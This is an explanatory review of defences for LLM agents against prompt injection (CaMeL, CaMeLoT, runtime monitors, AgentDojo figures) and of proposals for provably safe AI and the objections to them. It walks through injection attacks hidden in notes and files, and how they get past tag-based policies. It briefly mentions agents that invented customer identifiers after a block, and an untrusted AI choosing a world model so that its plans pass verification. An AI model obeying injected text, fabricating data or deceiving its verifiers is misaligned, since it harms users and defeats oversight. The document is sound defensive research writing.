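In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a system that limits what an injected instruction can achieve even if a model obeys it. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A *privileged* model sees Alice's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, extracts the address and the name, fetches the document and sends it.
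2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It does not show the results to the privileged model.
3. When the program has to extract something from text, the interpreter calls a *quarantined* model. This model reads the notes but has no tools, and it can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
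5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, but they resemble Bell and LaPadula's security levels more than unforgeable tokens.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that tells AI assistants to delete Alice's files. The program won't delete them, because it was complete before any model read the notes and contains no such step. The attacker could instead trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The split between two models, which Willison proposed in 2023, does not stop this attack by itself, but the tags can, because they record that the address came from the notes. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter refuses to send the document or asks Alice first.

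Tracking where data came from is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a flag to "yes" and changes it only if a secret condition fails. If the condition holds, the program leaves the flag alone, so CaMeL's interpreter does not tag it as secret, even though its value reveals the secret. They therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. The theorem covers the randomness of language models but not leaks through whether a program finishes. The interpreter in the proof is also the program that calls the model.

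Even if a guarantee holds for each agent, it may not hold for a group of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others. If the first agent inserts text from a database into its request, the next agent treats that text as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data separately and having CaMeL's interpreter keep untrusted data out of the instructions. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and in none when instructions and data were sent separately.

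### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated offices, banks, chat channels and travel agencies, with attacks hidden in the data. Several groups have rerun CaMeL on it, and the results depend heavily on the setup. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, and an earlier one called Progent each completed 59. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small Claude model, and it completed 49.

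Garby and colleagues measured how much of the loss comes from the policies. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models:

| Setup | Tasks completed, by model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 and 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 and 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

Some tasks require what the policies forbid. If Alice asks her assistant to pay a bill that arrived as a file, the amount and the recipient must come from an untrusted source. In Garby and colleagues' own agent, the model can mark such a value as trusted when it writes the plan. With its tracking always on, this agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false request.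 A forged bill gets the same tags as a genuine one if both arrive in the same way.

Planning without seeing the data can prevent CaMeL from completing tasks even when there are no policies. If the notes refer to another file for Bob's address, an ordinary agent opens that file, while CaMeL can do so only if the privileged model's plan allowed for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points.

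CaMeL's protection against new steps in the plan does not depend on which attacks someone has tried, so it may still help with stronger models. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, but those attacks came from a fixed list. The researchers note that a large public competition, where people could adapt their attacks, found weaknesses in every leading model tested.

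The approach also needs tools with a clear meaning. Policies are hard to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because a click at the same coordinates may log the user in or delete a file, depending on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model has to plan for every screen that might appear, so an average plan has about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. A fixed plan still does not secure the data that flows through it, so a false report about the screen can send the program down the wrong branch.

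### Rules about whole plans

CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a state machine, and a model checker compares this with rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Two of their rules for an agent that handles security alerts are, in simplified form:

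- always (isolate computer ⇒ approval already requested)
- always (open ticket ⇒ eventually (resolve ticket or escalate ticket))

The rule about tickets is a liveness property, and by Schneider's theorem, a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it cannot enforce such properties. CaMeLoT can check the rule because the entire plan is available in advance. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

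Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans that each broke one rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one, as expected, because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that become known only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a file. The rules also cover only the calls, so a plan that marks a real break-in as resolved satisfies the rule about tickets.

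### Blocked steps and finished tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. It describes runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent proposes them, as the most mature part of the field. For example, rules written in AgentSpec, a language for this purpose, prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe actions by agents that run code, and each rule took milliseconds to check. Such guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead.

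Writing the rules is harder. On a benchmark for translating task descriptions into a formal planning language, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. Current models probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a verifier cannot catch the mistakes that remain.

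Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent finishes its task safely. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. After a refusal, the agents often made up customer identifiers, which the monitor also blocked, and the task stalled. The study used two fairly small models and nobody has replicated its figures, so Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest rating for certainty.

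The loss may be avoidable. The Agent-C system steers the model towards a permitted tool call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. In tests with Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and its success at the tasks rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. The robot's shield similarly avoids dead ends, because its designers worked out beforehand that every permitted state has a safe way forward. A monitor that checks only the next tool call doesn't guarantee that a safe way forward exists.

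### A permitted email

Suppose a policy forbids Alice's assistant to send the secret plan to anyone and allows it to email her colleague Bob. The interpreter can enforce both rules exactly, because it tracks the tags of every file and the recipient of every message. The assistant then emails Bob that a supplier has changed banks and that he should pay this month's invoice into a new account. The email has no attachment and goes to a trusted recipient. If the privileged model generated the text itself, no part of it comes from an untrusted source. The email passes every check, but if the supplier has not changed banks, Bob sends the money to the wrong account.

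Better tracking can prevent leaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) permits email, an injected prompt can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can stop such a message if the data carries the right tags. But to stop the email about the invoice, a policy would have to determine whether the text is true and what Bob will conclude from it, and tags don't record these things.

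Alice could approve every message herself, but Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval start agreeing to everything. Designers could also restrict the assistant to fixed templates with a few blanks, such as a meeting time. The monitor could then check the time against Alice's calendar, but the assistant could no longer answer an ordinary letter.

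## Proposals to prove that AI is safe in the world

A monitor that could stop the false email about the invoice would need a model of the world outside the computer. Some researchers want to build such models and use them to prove that AI systems will not do serious harm.

### Machines that act only on proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to build machines that act only when given a proof. The proposal relies on the fact that even a superintelligent AI cannot make a sound proof checker accept a false theorem.

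Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early versions proved modest properties, such as that a program never treats one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much stronger properties, and they want chips that run only proof-carrying code. They would also fit drones, laboratory machines and other devices with "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks each action against a formal specification before the device carries it out. Higher-level contracts would restrict how people can change the device contracts, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

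Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus, pays a laboratory to make the DNA, and releases the virus from drones. In the world Tegmark and Omohundro describe, any one of several checks would stop the attack. The chips would not run uncertified AI, the design software would not produce a virus without a proof that the virus was safe for humans, and neither the DNA machine nor the drones would start without a proof of safety.

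Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect powerful systems of this kind to be neural networks, because they consider the workings of networks too messy to verify. They propose that networks discover useful algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof. Nobody can yet do this for anything like a language model. The compact proofs that researchers have extracted from networks concern tasks such as finding the largest of four numbers. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says that applying formal methods to the learned component itself is a nonstarter. If the rewriting never works, operators of such chips will have to give up the most capable models or relax the rule.

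### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework. Tegmark and Omohundro helped to write it, along with Christian Szegedy, who drew attention to adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview with two other co-authors, describes it as a three-part system for governing an AI's behaviour:

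- The *world model* takes a description of the present situation and of the AI's actions, and gives the possible consequences with their probabilities.
- The *safety specification* takes a possible course of events and classifies it as acceptable or unacceptable.
- The *verifier* takes the AI system, the world model and the specification. If it succeeds, it gives a certificate that other people can check.

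Let M be the world model, π the AI's way of choosing actions, and S the set of acceptable courses of events. A typical certificate would establish that

P(the course of events is outside S, given M and π) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest risk that people are willing to accept.

Suppose the car needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road and 100 on ice, and the AI starts to brake 50 metres from the wall. If the world model gives ice a probability of 0.001, the verifier can certify that the car hits the wall with a probability of at most 0.001. Designers who are unsure how common ice is can require the bound to hold for every model in a set. When the set includes models that give ice a probability of up to 0.01, the certified bound rises to 0.01. On a frosty morning when half the roads are icy, both proofs are still valid for their models, but the real probability of hitting the wall is about 0.5.

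The framework grades the world model, the specification and the verifier separately. World models range from no explicit model at the bottom of the scale, through simulators that are themselves trained networks and then causal models that human experts have audited, to models near the top that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete formal account of what people want. Verifiers range from no quantitative guarantee, through tests and statistical estimates, to proved bounds. A project can therefore begin modestly and improve one part at a time. However, a perfect verifier adds little if the world model is a network that nobody understands, because all the model's errors carry over into the proof.

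### Proofs about symbols

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. The philosopher James Fetzer made the same argument about ordinary programs in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. An abstract machine follows its rules by definition, so a theorem about a program on such a machine can be certain. A physical computer follows the rules only if its parts work, and people can learn this only by observation. Any proof about what the physical computer will do must therefore assume that its parts work. Fetzer concluded that program verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in principle.

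Ten verification researchers protested in a joint letter, but teams on later projects concede the point. The seL4 team, for example, lists among its assumptions that the processor works as modeled.

Dickson extends the argument from the computer to everything around it, using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs. They proved nothing about the descent itself, and a short circuit could still have caused the software to fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40, which is a welcome improvement but far from a guarantee of a safe landing.

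One reply is that people cross some five million bridges every day, although engineers designed them with approximate models. Dickson answers that such models provide estimates and tolerances, and that advocates of guaranteed safe AI promise more. The framework does allow for probabilistic bounds, which meet part of the objection. A bound can account for uncertainty that the designers know about, such as the chance of ice, but it does not protect against an effect they left out of the model, as processor architects left out cache timing before Spectre.

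Probabilities are also less reliable when someone is trying to cause a failure. A verifier can treat the weather as random because the weather doesn't depend on the car's certificate. But someone who has read the certificate can pour water on the road on a freezing night, so the verifier has to assume the worst case for anything an attacker can influence.

Similarly, a proof about a machine's design may not hold for the machine someone buys. If a DNA synthesizer came with a proof that it cannot make dangerous sequences, Dickson asks how its owner would know that it matches the design in the proof and has no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less chance to check which program is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that erase a device's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. These could protect a correctly built machine,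 but they would not detect one that was built incorrectly. Dickson expects that people would need continuous physical inspections to do that.

Two participants in the debate sketched a bet on something much simpler, a mechanical lock. The sceptic would win if, by the end of 2026, nobody had produced a lock design formally verified to be impossible to pick, or if fewer than three physical copies existed. The other side would win if experts had tried and failed to pick such a lock by the end of 2027. This is a fair test of the first objection because it requires modelling metal and tools, but not people.

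### Threats that are too complex to model

Dickson's second objection is that the gravest threats involve people, whom nobody can model precisely enough. To determine whether a new virus is harmful, a verifier would have to predict what it would do inside a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell with two billion atoms, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

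The third objection is that even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 zettabytes.

Omohundro replies that simulation is only one way to prove something about a model. His example is the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Let m be the mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from the resting point and v the speed. The equation of motion is

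m · (rate of change of v) = −k · x.

The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² changes at the rate v · (m · (rate of change of v) + kx), which is zero by the equation of motion, so energy is an invariant. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. For a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of one joule, this limit is 10 centimetres. The proof covers all future times without simulating any of them. It requires only an upper limit on the energy, not measurements of the exact position and speed.

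This is a good answer for springs and for many machines that engineers can build to be predictable. For a virus in a human body, nobody knows of a comparable quantity that stays within safe limits.

Defenders also reply that many useful properties need no model of a body. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain known pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place, stop after a set time or obey a remote off switch. The specification for the synthesizer could require comparing each sequence with a list of forbidden ones. For the chip with a time limit, the verifier doesn't need to know the AI's goals, or even what program is running.

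Tegmark and Omohundro make both this claim and the stronger one that Dickson's critics fault him for attacking. Their design software requires a proof that a molecule is safe for humans, and a list of known pathogens cannot provide one for a new virus. The narrow properties avoid the second and third objections because they do not require such a proof.

Even narrow properties need to be specified carefully. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can gain access without valid credentials. They also recount that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock that opens only for the correct code satisfies their specification, even if the code is easy to guess.

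The narrow approach fails for some threats. Dickson asks how a verifier could determine whether a chatbot's reply will spread misinformation. The reader may post the reply, put it in a speech or ignore it. Even an authentic photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. A proof would have to cover what readers come to believe, which a list of forbidden texts would not capture.

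### Whether AI can build the models

In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro argues in general that people should design systems whose safety can be verified, and that AI will soon make this much easier. He expects powerful adversaries within a decade and warns that people may die in the transition to provably safe technology.

The prediction about proofs has held up well, as the Anthropic project and AlphaProof Code show. Keles observes that people used to ask how to prove a property and now ask what they still cannot prove.

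This does not refute Dickson, who had already granted that AI would help with theorem proving but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. He thought expert-level AI would only add to the millions of hours that human experts have already spent on physics and biology, and that superintelligence would arrive too late to protect people from AI.

AI could well speed up modelling too, since it can propose and test many models at once, but mistakes in a model are harder to catch than mistakes in a proof. A small proof-checking program rejects a false proof in seconds, while finding the errors in a false model of an infection requires experiments, which may take years and still miss the case that matters. An untrusted AI could even choose a model that makes its plans look safe, and the proof checker would accept the resulting proof.

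### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safe AI through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in a particular setting, such as a power grid. Limiting the setting weakens the second and third objections, because engineers already have good models of power grids and measure them constantly.

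ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, an early argument for this research, counts about 30 papers on formal methods in AI in 2023, up from three in 2018, while papers on large language models had passed 1,000 a year. Dalrymple adds in a note that the major AI companies were pursuing safety approaches that did not aim for proof-like guarantees.

Kathleen Fisher, who was to become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, comes from the more practical side of the field and led the DARPA programme that put verified software on Boeing's helicopter. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, she and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services discuss how proofs can protect critical infrastructure against cyberattacks that use AI.

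### What experts are asking now

Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving also focused on infrastructure when they surveyed formal-methods experts for the research organisation RAND in June 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. That question is much narrower than whether an AI is safe in the world, and Dickson's second and third objections hardly apply to it.

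Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Resolution, forecasts that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips will be verified by 2027. One compiler, CompCert, was verified without AI. Linux is far larger than anything in the seL4 tradition. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of kernel code that set up encrypted connections in the WireGuard protocol. The project would prove that this code, about 0.003 percent of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines, is memory-safe and follows the protocol.

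Size alone is a weak reason to doubt Irving, given that Claude needed only weeks for 123 libraries. The meaning of "verified" matters more. Proving that large parts of Linux never corrupt memory seems feasible on his schedule. Proving full correctness would require a specification of what Linux should do, including its thousands of device drivers, and nobody has written one. For chips, proving that the instructions give the right results would not rule out attacks like Spectre.

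Security specialists see proofs as useful but not as the first priority. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work by importance. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, while a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first. The verification entry covers mechanisms that prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI sending out data without permission. One of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper discloses that this recommendation could benefit the company.

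RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies the narrow approach to a whole building, with a design that would protect trained models from the most capable foreign governments. The design divides the computers into separate zones, connects some of them through devices that let data pass in only one direction, and uses formally verified protocols for traffic between zones. Operators must accept limited connectivity and software they cannot freely change. These measures can make a model's weights very hard to steal, but the model's answers still have to leave the building, and the proofs about the protocols do not cover what people do with those answers.
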